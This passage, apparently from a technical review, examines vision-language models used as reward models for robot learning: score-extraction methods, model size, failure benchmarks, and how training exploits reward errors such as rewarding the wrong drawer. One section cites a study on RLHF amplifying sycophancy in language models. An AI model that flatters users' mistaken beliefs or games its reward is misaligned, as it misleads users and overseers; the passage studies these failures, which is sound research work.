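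This calculation may be unreliable. In another comparison in the same paper, a model matches the 8B model's accuracies on familiar videos to two decimal places but scores only 60.25% on prompt matching with unfamiliar videos. If it is the same model, the result varied by 3.2 points between evaluations, more than the gain from 8 to 14 billion parameters. The gain from 1 to 8 billion is harder to dismiss because it appears in both tasks and in every column of the table.

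### Written percentages and the probability of "True"

The method used to get a score from a VLM can matter as much as what the model has learned. Generative value learning (GVL), the method of Ma and colleagues described earlier, prompts the model to write a percentage for each frame and shuffles the frames so that it cannot just write rising numbers. The first frame stays in place because without it the model often couldn't tell whether a drawer was opening or closing, since both are physically possible. The model sees all the frames at once and writes the percentages one after another, so each can depend on the earlier ones.

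A model that writes a number for each of 30 frames has to keep the frames apart, format the numbers correctly and make them consistent with one another. Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores of open models to these demands rather than to a poor understanding of the video. Their method, TOPReward, instead uses the probability the model assigns to "True" for increasingly long clips, each starting at the beginning of the video.

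Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6 to four successive clips of a robot kneeling down. The probabilities rise with each clip, so the VOC is 1. If the same model writes "50%" whenever it has to give a number, its written answers contain no order, even though its estimate of whether the robot is kneeling changes from clip to clip.

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on 33 collections from Open X-Embodiment.

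| Model | VOC with GVL | VOC with TOPReward |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | −0.019 | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.218 | 0.874 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.572 | 0.430 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro looks far better than either of the open 8B models with GVL but comes last with TOPReward. Qwen3-VL-8B follows a robot's progress quite well when it doesn't have to write numbers, although the GVL results alone might suggest that an 8B model is too small to do so.

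Gemini 2.5 Pro's last place is probably misleading too. Google's interface wraps every question in a chat template, formatting that marks the turns of a conversation, and Chen and colleagues found that such templates interfere with TOPReward. Adding one to Qwen3-VL-8B's question lowered its average VOC on three other collections from 0.945 to 0.500.

Better extraction may also lead to better policies. Chen and colleagues trained a robot to imitate demonstrations, using TOPReward to give more weight to steps that raised the probability of "True". This improved results on all six tasks, with ten trials each, compared with ordinary imitation of the same demonstrations.

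### Are small models only bad at writing numbers?

Some of the GVL results look like failures to write usable numbers. Molmo2-8B's average VOC was exactly 0.000 on most of the 33 collections. A model that understood nothing but wrote varied guesses would score slightly above zero on some collections and slightly below on others. Exact zeros are more likely if the model gave every frame the same number or produced answers that the software could not use. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in their benchmark, where many untrained models' answers clustered at 0%, 50%, 100% or a few other values. After training, the answers spread smoothly over the whole range.

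But GVL and TOPReward differ in more than the form of the answer. GVL shuffles the frames and asks about all of them together, while TOPReward shows them in order and asks about each clip separately. Open models might be able to write numbers but bad at sorting out shuffled frames. Asking for a written percentage after each of TOPReward's clips would show whether writing numbers is the problem, because only the form of the answer would differ from TOPReward's method.

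The clips also get longer as the video goes on, so a model could get a high VOC just by giving "True" a higher probability after longer clips. Chen and colleagues showed that TOPReward measures more than clip length. They scored complete videos of successes with the right instruction and with instructions from other tasks. The average log-probability was −1.68 with the right instruction (a probability of about 0.19) and −5.04 with a wrong one (about 0.006). The videos were the same, so their length cannot explain the difference. In a separate test on 150 successes and 129 failures with Qwen3-VL-8B, a score based on TOPReward had an AUROC of 0.939, while using GVL's VOC as the score gave 0.728. The untrained 8B model's probabilities for "True" therefore contain a good deal of information about success that its written percentages do not.

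Liang and colleagues got much weaker results for TOPReward when they compared it with Robometer. Using the same Qwen3-VL-8B, they measured a VOC of only about 0.4 on both their test sets. TOPReward's rank agreement on attempts of different quality was 0.13, lower than the 0.19 for GVL with GPT-5 mini. They computed VOC with an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation, but this can hardly explain the gap, because Chen and colleagues still found 0.856 with the ordinary correlation. The videos were different, and a chat template alone could cause a drop of roughly this size. Each team also found its own method better. Until someone reconciles these results, 0.874 is better read as TOPReward's performance under favourable conditions than as the result an engineer should expect.

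Having to write a number cannot explain all the errors of untrained models either. Qwen2.5-VL 72B's error in estimating progress nearly doubled when the picture and the demonstration came from different camera angles. The model has to write a percentage in both cases, so the extra error must come from matching the images. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TOPReward, too, is probably unreliable when success depends on precise alignment or small objects, because the model may not detect the difference.

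At most, this shows that weak written scores from an open 8B model are poor evidence of weak video understanding. It is unclear how much of the scores' weakness comes from writing numbers and how much from shuffling.

Reading a probability can be less accurate than other ways of extracting a score. Lian and colleagues compared several methods while training their reward models, including one that uses the probability of the word "yes" and one that combines information from several layers of the network. On unfamiliar videos, the two were about equally accurate at judging physical quality, at 78.5% for the "yes" method and 80.1% for the multi-layer method. For the match with the prompt, the "yes" method reached 31.4% and the multi-layer method 60.3%. The "yes" method fell below 50% because training had pushed many videos onto the same few scores, and a tie does not count as a correct ranking.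 This 29-point gap is about four times the gain from increasing model size from 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same task.

### How much of a trend belongs to size

Within a family of off-the-shelf models, differences in reward data are unlikely to explain much of a size trend, because the models usually share most of their training data. Score extraction might explain much of it. If small models are worse at writing numbers in the required format, a benchmark that uses written numbers will show a steeper trend than one that uses probabilities. The steeper trend is accurate for an engineer who plans to use written numbers, but it exaggerates how much better the larger models understand what the robot did. This doesn't apply to the CLIP-style models of 2023, which don't generate text.

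Chen and colleagues did not run GVL with the 32B version of Qwen3-VL, so they cannot show whether the trend is steeper with written numbers. With TOPReward, the fourfold increase in size made no consistent difference. The larger model had a slightly higher VOC on Open X-Embodiment (0.890 against 0.874) and a higher AUROC for success (0.965 against 0.939). But its VOC was lower on the team's own collection of robot videos (0.864 against 0.942), and it was also slightly worse at matching videos with the right instructions.

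Training data can account for differences between models from different families, companies or years that are as large as any researchers have attributed to size. A single 4B network's error ranged from 0.845 to 1.450 depending on its training videos. This range of 0.605 is almost as wide as the gap between the untrained Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 72B. A ranking that mixes models with different training can therefore show a strong size trend, or none, for reasons unrelated to size.

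Size still has an effect of its own, at least among small models. *SoliReward* kept the data and extraction method fixed and found that going from 1 to 8 billion parameters improved accuracy on unfamiliar videos by 4 to 5 points. From about 4 billion parameters upwards, the effect depends on the benchmark. A better experiment would score the same videos with, say, the 4B, 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, each with and without reward-specific training, using both written numbers and token probabilities. These twelve combinations would show whether training and better extraction mainly help small models or help all sizes equally.

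An engineer whose small model gives poor rewards can try reading the reward from a token probability without waiting for that experiment. This requires no training, only access to the model's probabilities and one pass per clip. If a hundred or so labelled attempts show that it doesn't help, the next thing to try is training on failures similar to the robot's own, which may well improve the rewards more than doubling the model's size would.

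## Tasks that larger models still misjudge

If a robot earns a high reward without opening a drawer, a larger reward model may or may not help, depending on the cause. The model may be unable to distinguish a closed drawer from an open one. The image may not show the difference, for example because the gripper hides the gap. The instruction may not make clear how far the drawer has to open. If the robot never learns to open the drawer, the reward may be accurate and the arm too weak.

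A larger model may pick up more detail and interpret a vague instruction better, but it cannot move the camera or strengthen the arm. An engineer can often narrow down the cause by showing a person the same video and instruction. If the person judges the attempt easily, the problem is in the model, though adding parameters does not always help.

### Three poses the humanoid did not learn

In the 2023 experiments by Rocamonde and colleagues, the humanoid did not reliably hold three of eight poses even with rewards from ViT-bigG-14. With the best policy from four training runs, it put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. Changes to the prompts and training settings brought no major improvement. Goal-baseline regularization left the results about the same at an α of 0.2 and made them worse at higher values.

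The difficulty with the hands-on-hips pose probably comes from the model. The robot can take the pose, since it did so in most attempts, and a person could recognize it on video. Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that CLIP confuses it with ordinary standing, which is plausible because the two poses differ so little. ViT-bigG-14 receives an image 224 pixels wide and divides it into 256 patches, and moving a hand from the robot's side to its hip changes only a few of them. However, the rater may have watched a sharper video, so the small image could be part of the problem.

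Rocamonde and colleagues give the same explanation for the crossed arms, but here the robot's body could also be the cause. Each arm has two motors at the shoulder and one at the elbow, and it ends in a ball instead of a hand. Since no attempt succeeded, there is no proof that the arms can cross. The rater's rules exclude hands that touch without crossing, which may mean that some robots got that far. It is easy to test whether the arms can cross in a simulator, where the joint angles can be set directly. If no combination crosses the arms, the body is the cause. If one does, CLIP can score a picture of that pose and a picture of ordinary standing. A lower score for the crossed arms would confirm the explanation, while a higher score would mean that training failed to find the pose.

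The main suspected cause of the failure to stand on one leg is the robot's body. The researchers suggest that its round feet make the pose very hard or even impossible, but this is also only a conjecture, and "impossible" may be too strong. The pass mark was 50 steps, which is three quarters of a second at the simulator's default of 0.015 seconds per step. A robot that cannot balance for long might still manage that, although the rules also required that it not be losing its balance. One way to test the explanation would be to train the robot with a hand-written reward for keeping one foot off the floor. If it still failed, the VLM would probably not be the cause.

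The researchers' prediction that more capable models will overcome most such limitations therefore applies, at best, only to the two arm poses. It may already have come true for those poses, because many newer VLMs accept much larger images than ViT-bigG-14 does.

### Two drawers and a toy monkey

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model released in September 2025, misjudged three videos that Lee and colleagues published of their real robot arm. They also asked the model to describe each video in detail.

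In one video, the robot was supposed to pull a drawer out. The gripper missed the handle and dropped to its right, and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. In the model's description, the fingers close around the handle and the arm pulls back, "dragging the wooden box with it". Lee and colleagues think that the model filled in a typical story from partial evidence. But the drawer does not open in this story either, because the model took it for a box and described the whole box as moving. Either the model also misinterpreted the scene, or the description is a poor guide to the score. The description came from a separate request, so it cannot show how the score arose.

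In another video the robot did open the drawer, but the model gave it 2 out of 5. The description covers only three seconds and ends with the gripper in front of the handle, "ready to grasp". Lee and colleagues conclude that the model fails to track what happens late in a video. The model may also never have received the decisive frame, since Google's interface samples one frame per second by default and a drawer can open in less time than that. Sending the last frame separately would show which explanation is right. If the frame was missing, a larger model would have made the same mistake.

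The last video shows the robot holding a toy monkey above a yellow towel. The task was to pick up the monkey and move it on top of the towel. The model again gave 5 out of 5, and described the gripper lowering the toy onto the towel. The researchers call the toy "obviously hovering" in a caption, but call the final frame ambiguous in the text. From a single camera, a toy just above a towel can look much like one resting on it.

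The instruction also does not say that the robot has to let go of the toy. Under the guidelines that Lee and colleagues wrote for their benchmark, releasing the object can count as a minor requirement. A toy held against the towel would then deserve a 4, and a score of 5 would be only one level too high. A toy held in mid-air would deserve less. Rocamonde and colleagues expect this kind of problem to remain even after models improve. If the description leaves out what the person wants, the reward will be wrong, and the risk grows with the complexity of the task. They suggest using a VLM that can discuss the task with the user first.

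Mistakes like the one with the closed drawer matter most early in training, when nearly every attempt is a failure. Suppose a robot opens the drawer in 10 of 100 attempts, and the model gives top marks to 8 of the 10 successes and 9 of the 90 failures. The model is right about 89 of the 100 attempts, yet more than half of the attempts it rewards are failures.

### Contact that the camera barely shows

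Three selected videos cannot show how common such errors are. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 robot recordings from 14 public sources and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. About three quarters of the failures arose naturally. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model judges correctly, so guessing gives 0.50.

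Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.77. Larger models did better on average: the reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL scored 0.53 with 2 billion parameters, 0.65 with 4 billion and 0.69 with 8 billion, and Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.75 with 31 billion. But accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of evidence. The best models made few mistakes when they only had to see which object had moved, but did little better than guessing when success depended on whether the robot had made contact. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks. In typical failures of this kind, a peg stops just short of its hole, or a gripper looks closed but holds nothing.

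When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer that the robot had succeeded, as Gemini Robotics-ER did with the closed drawer. Longer reasoning did not correct this, and the models tended to reason longer when they were wrong.

It is hard to say how many contact errors come from the model and how many from the recording. Navasardyan and colleagues cropped the recordings to the region that decides the outcome, which raised the strongest model's accuracy by a little over two percentage points. Cropping adds no information, so the model had missed at least some evidence in the original recordings. But the gain was small. The remaining evidence may be too fine for the model to detect, or the gripper may hide it from the camera. For detecting a peg one millimetre short of its hole, a wrist camera or a force sensor seems a better investment than more parameters.

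Reward-specific training did not solve the problem either. RoboReward 8B scored 0.62 on FailBench, while the general-purpose Qwen3-VL 8B scored 0.69. Some of the gap may come from converting RoboReward's 1-to-5 scores into a yes or no. But Navasardyan and colleagues could compare five specialized models with their base models, and all five did worse. This strengthens the suspicion that such models partly learn how their makers constructed the failures.

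FailBench appeared in September 2026 but did not test GPT-6 Astra, which may judge contact better than the models it tested, given Astra's low error on RoboRewardBench.

### One model, many robots

Gemini 3 Pro's error varied widely between robots in the January 2026 comparison by Lee and colleagues. Its MAE was 0.851 overall, but 0.370 on a collection of simple pick-and-place tasks from UC San Diego and 1.491 on a collection from the Korean institute KAIST, in which a robot moves objects without grasping them. The two collections contain 100 and 53 videos, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

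The effect of size varied just as much. The table shows the error of several models on four of the 23 collections.

| Model | Pick and place (San Diego) | Moving without grasping (KAIST) | Austin VIOLA | Two-armed robot (Tokyo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.430 | 1.566 | 2.733 | 1.690 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.840 | 1.453 | 1.617 | 1.310 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 0.910 | 1.151 | 0.850 | 1.704 |
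| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 1.060 | 0.887 | 0.267 | 2.141 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.920 | 1.094 | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.540 | 0.755 | 0.700 | 1.085 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.480 | 0.774 | 0.317 | 1.592 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.370 | 1.491 | 0.283 | 1.789 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.100 | 0.396 | 1.200 | 1.394 |

On Austin VIOLA, the Qwen2.5-VL family's error falls sharply as model size increases, from 2.733 to 0.267. On the two-armed robot, however, the family's largest model has the highest error of all 22 models compared, and Qwen3-VL 4B, one of the smallest, has the lowest.

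Comparing models on one collection also helps to locate the cause of an error. The videos and instructions cannot be the main cause of Gemini 3 Pro's errors on the KAIST collection, because GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL 8B had about half its error on the same material. Other Gemini models seem to share this weakness, since five of the six had errors above 1.1 on this collection. The exception was Flash-Lite, the lowest tier, with 0.849.

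The two-armed robot is a different case, because no model had an error below 1. Always answering 3 can never be off by more than 2, so Qwen2.5-VL 72B, at 2.141, did worse than that constant answer could do. Random misperception is unlikely to produce this. More likely, the model's scores conflict systematically with the labels, either because it overrates a certain kind of failure or because it interprets the instructions differently from the people and models that made the labels. The distribution of labels may also contribute. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) built their own test from RoboRewardBench and report that a score of 1 is the most common label in it. A model that tends to see success would do very badly on a collection with many such labels. They also found that merely rewording an instruction could flip a verdict from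 failure to success, an error that average accuracy does not show, and that larger models were not reliably more consistent.

An engineer with a two-armed robot therefore learns little from a model's overall rank. GPT-6 Astra's lower average in October 2026 has the same limitation, because it does not show which robots the model now judges better.

### Where a person looks and what a robot sees

Benchmarks of robot videos mix many skills, but two studies of perception isolated a single skill and compared accuracy with model size directly. Neither found that larger models were more accurate.

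For *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) photographed a person looking at one of two to four objects on a table, then asked people and 111 VLMs which object it was. People answered correctly 89% of the time. Guessing would give about 42%, and 94 of the VLMs did not do significantly better. Estimated size explained less than 1% of the differences in accuracy between models, and release date less than 3%.

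These percentages are less conclusive than they look, because when most models are close to guessing, there is little difference in accuracy for size to explain. The researchers also left models with more than 100 billion parameters out of the size analysis, but their later tests of five models included GPT-5.2, from December 2025. It was right 64% of the time with two objects on the table, 46% with three and 31% with four, where guessing gives 50%, 33% and 25%.

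The same tests showed that GPT-5.2 relied on the direction of the person's head and practically ignored the eyes. It answered correctly for 45% of the photographs in which the head pointed at the object the person was looking at, but for only 28% of those in which it pointed at a different object. Sharper pictures did not help, and people had managed the task with pictures of the same low resolution, so the pictures contained enough information.

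Zhang and colleagues suspect that VLMs misjudge gaze because of their training data. In most photographs the head and eyes point the same way, so a model seldom needs the eyes to tell where someone is looking. To test this, they fine-tuned GazeLLE, a specialized gaze model, on about 1,600 of their own photographs. Its accuracy rose from 16% to 34% on photographs in which the head and eyes pointed in different directions. This result supports their explanation only weakly, because GazeLLE is not a VLM and the same few people appear in the training and test photographs.

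Some robot tasks depend directly on gaze, such as handing a tool to the person who is looking at it. The more general danger for rewards is that a model may rely on a large cue that is usually reliable when the correct answer depends on a small one. For example, a head usually points where the eyes do, and a gripper that reaches a drawer handle usually goes on to open the drawer. The score of 5 out of 5 for the closed drawer fits this pattern, although nobody has shown that it has the same cause as the gaze error. If it does, training on videos in which the usual cue is misleading would help more than training a larger model on the usual data.

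The other study concerns viewpoint. In a classic experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget, a child looks at a model of three mountains and has to pick the photograph that shows what someone on another side of it sees. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, replaced the mountains with cans and the other person with a doll, and gave 37 VLMs 241 questions of this kind. None did better than the 29% expected from guessing. Larger models scored very slightly lower, and size explained less than 2% of the differences in score. Larger models did do better on questions about what people in a picture intend to do, where size explained 28% of the differences.

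Most of the models scored well below 29%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the models consistently chose the view from their own camera, as young children choose their own view in Piaget's three-mountains task. Some low scores could also come from answers that did not fit the required format, especially among the weaker models. If Gao and colleagues are right, better visual perception alone would not fix the error, because the models were choosing the camera's view instead of the one the task asked for.

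The meaning of "left" and "right" in an instruction depends on the viewpoint. In their benchmark, Lee and colleagues define these words from the position of the robot's base, and use the camera's view only if the base is not visible. When the camera faces the robot from across the table, the robot's left is the camera's right. A reward model that judges "move the cup to the left" from the camera's view will then reward the wrong movement every time, and the policy will learn that movement. Placing the camera behind the robot removes the conflict, and so does an instruction such as "move the cup towards the window".

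The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, with GPT-4o among the strongest, so the result is not evidence about the models of late 2026. Qwen2.5-VL 72B had trouble when the camera angle changed, which suggests a related weakness, but that model is from early 2025.

### Mistakes and recovery

A robot that drops a bottle and picks it up again loses progress and then regains it. A good reward should fall and rise accordingly, but value-order correlation, a common measure of accuracy, penalizes a model for predicting the fall. Suppose the true progress in six successive frames is 0, 30, 50, 20, 40 and 70%, with the drop after the third frame. A model that predicts exactly these values scores only 0.71, while one that misses the drop and predicts steadily rising values scores a perfect 1.

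In October 2026, Wang, Niu and colleagues released a benchmark that addresses this, described in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. It contains 3,156 recordings, nearly 16 hours in all, of a robot that either turns and pushes parcels or scans and stores medicine bottles. Every recording ends in success, but in 263 the robot first makes a mistake, such as closing its gripper on nothing, and then recovers. People marked the stages of each task and the exact frames of each mistake. The researchers correlate a model's predictions with progress values based on these annotations, instead of with time.

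Within a stage, these progress values rise in a straight line. During a mistake, they fall as fast as they had been rising, or more slowly if they would otherwise drop below zero. They then rise again to reach their planned value at the end of the stage. For example, if progress is 0.30 and has been rising by 0.002 per frame, a mistake of 50 frames lowers it to 0.20. A mistake of 10 frames lowers it only to 0.28, even if the robot has dropped the bottle and has to start over. The drop therefore measures how long the mistake lasted, not how much work it undid, so a model that judged the lost work correctly would appear to be wrong.

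Wang and colleagues trained their own model, REMORA, for these two tasks. Its results suggest that errors in tracking progress can come from a lack of history. A single picture of a bottle in the bin does not show whether the robot has yet to pick it up or has just dropped it. On the parcel task, a version of the model that saw four moments spanning a tenth of a second had a mean absolute error of 0.0149 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.0114 when the four moments spanned three seconds, and 0.0110 with a memory that the model updates throughout the recording. However, only one of the 196 parcel test recordings contains a mistake, so this mainly shows that history helps a model recognize the stage of a task.

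Mistakes are more common in the bottle recordings, where 25 of 120 test cases contain one. On these recordings, the method of choosing a progress estimate from the model's output made the largest difference. REMORA assigns a probability to each of 201 levels of progress. If 0.2 and 0.8 are about equally likely, a tiny change in the probabilities can make the median jump from one to the other. With the same trained network, taking the median gave an error of 0.060, while choosing the likely level closest to the previous estimate gave 0.033. SARM, an earlier method trained on the same progress values, had an error of 0.035 and put the frames in a slightly better order.

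These averages don't measure how well either model follows mistakes. In the bottle recordings, frames with mistakes make up about 3% of the frames that belong to a task stage, so a model could miss many setbacks and still have a low error. Wang and colleagues also did not test general-purpose VLMs or compare model sizes. The best recent evidence on such models is still the November 2026 comparison of three Claude models, which suggests size helps, although even Opus 5.5 missed most setbacks. An engineer who needs a reward that reacts to a dropped bottle should therefore compare models on the frames around such drops, where a difference would be visible.

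## How optimization finds errors that accuracy scores hide

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg, a task known as Assemble-Nut. After every step, an off-the-shelf Qwen3-VL 8B classified the task as complete (1) or incomplete (0) from the video so far, and this output was the only reward. Over five training runs, the robot collected more and more reward but never completed the task. The model often output 1 too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut, and the robot learned to exploit this.

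The reward was poor from the start. On clips from three demonstrations, the model answered 1 for 5.3% of clips showing the task unfinished, but for only 0.6% of those showing it finished. Overall accuracy can still look good if most clips are unfinished, as in the drawer example of the last section. But training reinforces whatever behaviour earns a reward, so a rare false positive can become the robot's usual behaviour.

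Another task in the same paper shows that a reward can become slightly less accurate and still train a better policy. The robot had to move a can into the right container. With the original instruction, the model recognized every clip of the finished task but also accepted 26.1% of the unfinished ones, for a balanced accuracy of 87%. Gumbsch and colleagues then had a second VLM rewrite the instruction, mainly to remove false positives. With the new instruction, the model accepted no unfinished clips but missed 31.2% of the finished ones, and balanced accuracy fell to 84%. Policies trained with the new instruction succeeded clearly more often. When the model misses a success, the robot loses only one reward, which it can still earn on a later attempt.

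### Opening the wrong drawer

Wrong-object failures are especially easy to mistake for successes, because the robot does most of what the instruction describes. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should put an onion into a pot but puts an egg there instead. The correct score is 1 out of 5. RoboReward 4B gave the attempt a 4, while RoboReward 8B and the untrained Qwen3-VL models of both sizes gave it a 5.

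Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, found that such errors can make training less effective. They trained a real robot arm that at first succeeded in 20% of trials. Its success rate rose to 55% with rewards from RoboReward 4B and 85% with rewards from Robometer, in 20 trials each. They attribute the gap to RoboReward, which often ended attempts too early by giving top marks when the robot picked up the wrong object. Robometer seemed less prone to this error because its training included videos paired with instructions for other tasks.

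In October 2026, Luo and colleagues showed in *CriticHack* that Robometer makes the same kind of error. They told a simulated robot to open a cabinet's middle drawer by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. They counted a wrong-object failure if the robot failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The reward models judged each attempt from eight camera frames, while Luo and colleagues read the true outcome from the simulator's state.

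The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. In 512 test attempts, it opened the right drawer 17.2% of the time and had a wrong-object failure 14.1% of the time. Each training run then used 5,040 attempts. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
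| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The completion signal measures how far the middle drawer is open at the end. Wrong-object failures rose in every run with Robometer, while the change with the completion signal could easily be chance. Since the starting policy, task and learning algorithm were the same, the 9.2-point difference must come from the reward. Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result.

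Someone who looked only at the success rate would have concluded that Robometer worked. The count of wrong-object failures understates the problem because it excludes attempts in which the robot opened both drawers. When those are included, the share of attempts in which the robot pulled out the upper drawer rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 with the completion signal.

Robometer's published recipe does no better. It penalizes the robot for every step, adds Robometer's estimate of progress, and ends the attempt once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related experiment on the same task, this threshold ended 89% of wrong-object failures, counting them as successes, but only 73% of real successes.

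Wrong-object failures rose by about as much with RoboReward-8B as with Robometer, which has half as many parameters. The two reward models also differ in their training and in the kind of score they output, and the study does not include two sizes of the same model, so this comparison does not test the effect of size. The result shows only that the error is not unique to Robometer.

Luo and colleagues also ran the trained policies on a real robot arm, with a cabinet built to match the simulation. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, which for the trained policies are split evenly among three training runs.

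| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The gap of 14.2 points in wrong-object failures between the two trained groups has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the effect is real but its size is uncertain. The rise in success with Robometer could be due to chance. The robot did not learn further on the real cabinet, so these trials show that a behavior learned in simulation carries over to the real cabinet, but not what training on the real robot would have done.

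### Why successes and failures can grow together

It may seem odd that the same training makes a robot better at its task and also more likely to open the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues explain it with a standard result about training with a penalty for leaving the starting policy. Suppose attempt i has probability pᵢ under the starting policy and earns the reward rᵢ. Training chooses new probabilities qᵢ to maximize

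Σ qᵢ rᵢ − β Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The first sum is the expected reward. The second, called the KL divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and β sets the price of moving. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another brings no gain. This requires rᵢ − β log(qᵢ / pᵢ) to be the same for all attempts, and solving for qᵢ gives

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(rᵢ / β) / Z

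where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(rᵢ / β) and then rescales. A smaller β means stronger optimization.

The following example is invented, with shares close to those in the drawer task. In it, all attempts with the same outcome earn the same reward, and β is 0.2.

| Outcome | Share before | Reward | exp(reward / 0.2) | Share × weight | Share after |
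|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.60 | 20.1 | 3.41 | 51% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14% | 0.55 | 15.6 | 2.19 | 32% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.10 | 1.6 | 1.14 | 17% |

The reward correctly ranks successes above wrong-object failures, but both become more than twice as common with training, while the other failures, which receive very little reward, become less common. Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all attempts, even if it is below the reward for success. Wrong-object failures receive 0.55, and the average for all attempts before training is 0.25.

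With stronger optimization, it starts to matter which of the two top outcomes earns the higher reward. If β falls to 0.02 in this example, successes make up 94% of attempts and wrong-object failures only 6%. But if a wrong-object failure earned 0.65 instead of 0.55, the success rate would first rise from 17% to 42% at β = 0.2, then drop to 9% at β = 0.02, where wrong-object failures would reach 91%. An engineer who stopped at β = 0.2 would see the success rate more than double in either case, and couldn't tell from that whether further optimization would raise or lower it.

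Luo and colleagues observed such a collapse in a simpler version of the drawer experiment, where training could only change how often the robot used each of 24 fixed noise sequences to generate its movements. In two runs with Robometer and the learning algorithm GRPO, successes in 64 attempts fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53.

Individual attempts also changed as the formula predicts. For a second starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared 2,560 pairs of attempts, one before and one after training on Robometer, with the same random seed within each pair. Among attempts that had failed in some way other than choosing the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. So training mostly replaced attempts that achieved little with attempts that opened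 some drawer, rather than making the robot unlearn the task.

The argument also applies outside robotics and vision. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the same condition for language models that agree with a user's mistaken belief. On roughly 30 to 40% of their test prompts, reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score, and less common on the others.

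Real training follows the formula only approximately. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of language models rewarded by automatic checkers, points out that training takes small steps on parameters shared by all prompts, often with little or no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A robot's policy also shares parameters across situations. Training can produce behaviour the starting policy never showed, whereas the formula only reweights existing behaviour.

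Luo and colleagues checked how much this matters by choosing β so that the predicted rise in reward matched the rise observed during training. For Robometer, the formula then predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. The average increases over all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula did worse for a reward based on a small success classifier, predicting a 33.3-point gain in success when the robot gained 15.9. It seems fairly good at predicting which outcomes will become more common, but poor at predicting by how much.

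### What the overall AUROC leaves out

Before training, Robometer seemed accurate on the drawer task. On the starting policy's 512 attempts, its AUROC (the chance that a success outscores a failure) was 0.850. But most of the failures were easy to recognize. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures, and in the other 352 the robot usually made little progress.

The overall AUROC is a weighted average of two comparisons:

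A(success, any failure) = λ A(success, wrong object) + (1 − λ) A(success, other failure)

Here λ is the share of wrong-object failures among all failures, or 72 / 424 = 0.17. The AUROC was 0.539 against wrong-object failures, barely better than guessing, and 0.914 against the other failures. The formula gives 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85.

The easy failures therefore have almost five times the weight of the hard ones. Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Robometer came closer to this extreme in the study with the second starting policy. Over 20,992 attempts from before, during and after training, a success outscored a wrong-object failure only 37% of the time, but the overall AUROC was 0.813. Of the 16 attempts with the highest scores, 13 were wrong-object failures.

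Reporting the two comparisons separately would have exposed the weakness, but it would not have been enough to predict the effect of training. In the invented example, every success outscores every wrong-object failure, so the AUROC between them is 1, yet wrong-object failures still more than double at β = 0.2. This AUROC doesn't measure how much lower the alternatives score, and under weak optimization that gap determines which outcomes become more common.

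Luo and colleagues traced Robometer's error by scoring the same videos again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer does respond to the kind of task. But with "open the top drawer", videos in which the robot opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than videos in which it opened the top one (0.60). RoboReward-8B made the same mistake by a smaller margin. Both models apparently detect that the robot is opening a drawer but do not match "top" or "middle" to the right drawer. Training on more videos of unrelated tasks might not correct this. Luo and colleagues recommend training on videos of the same action on another object in the same scene.

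### Predicting which cube the robot will stack

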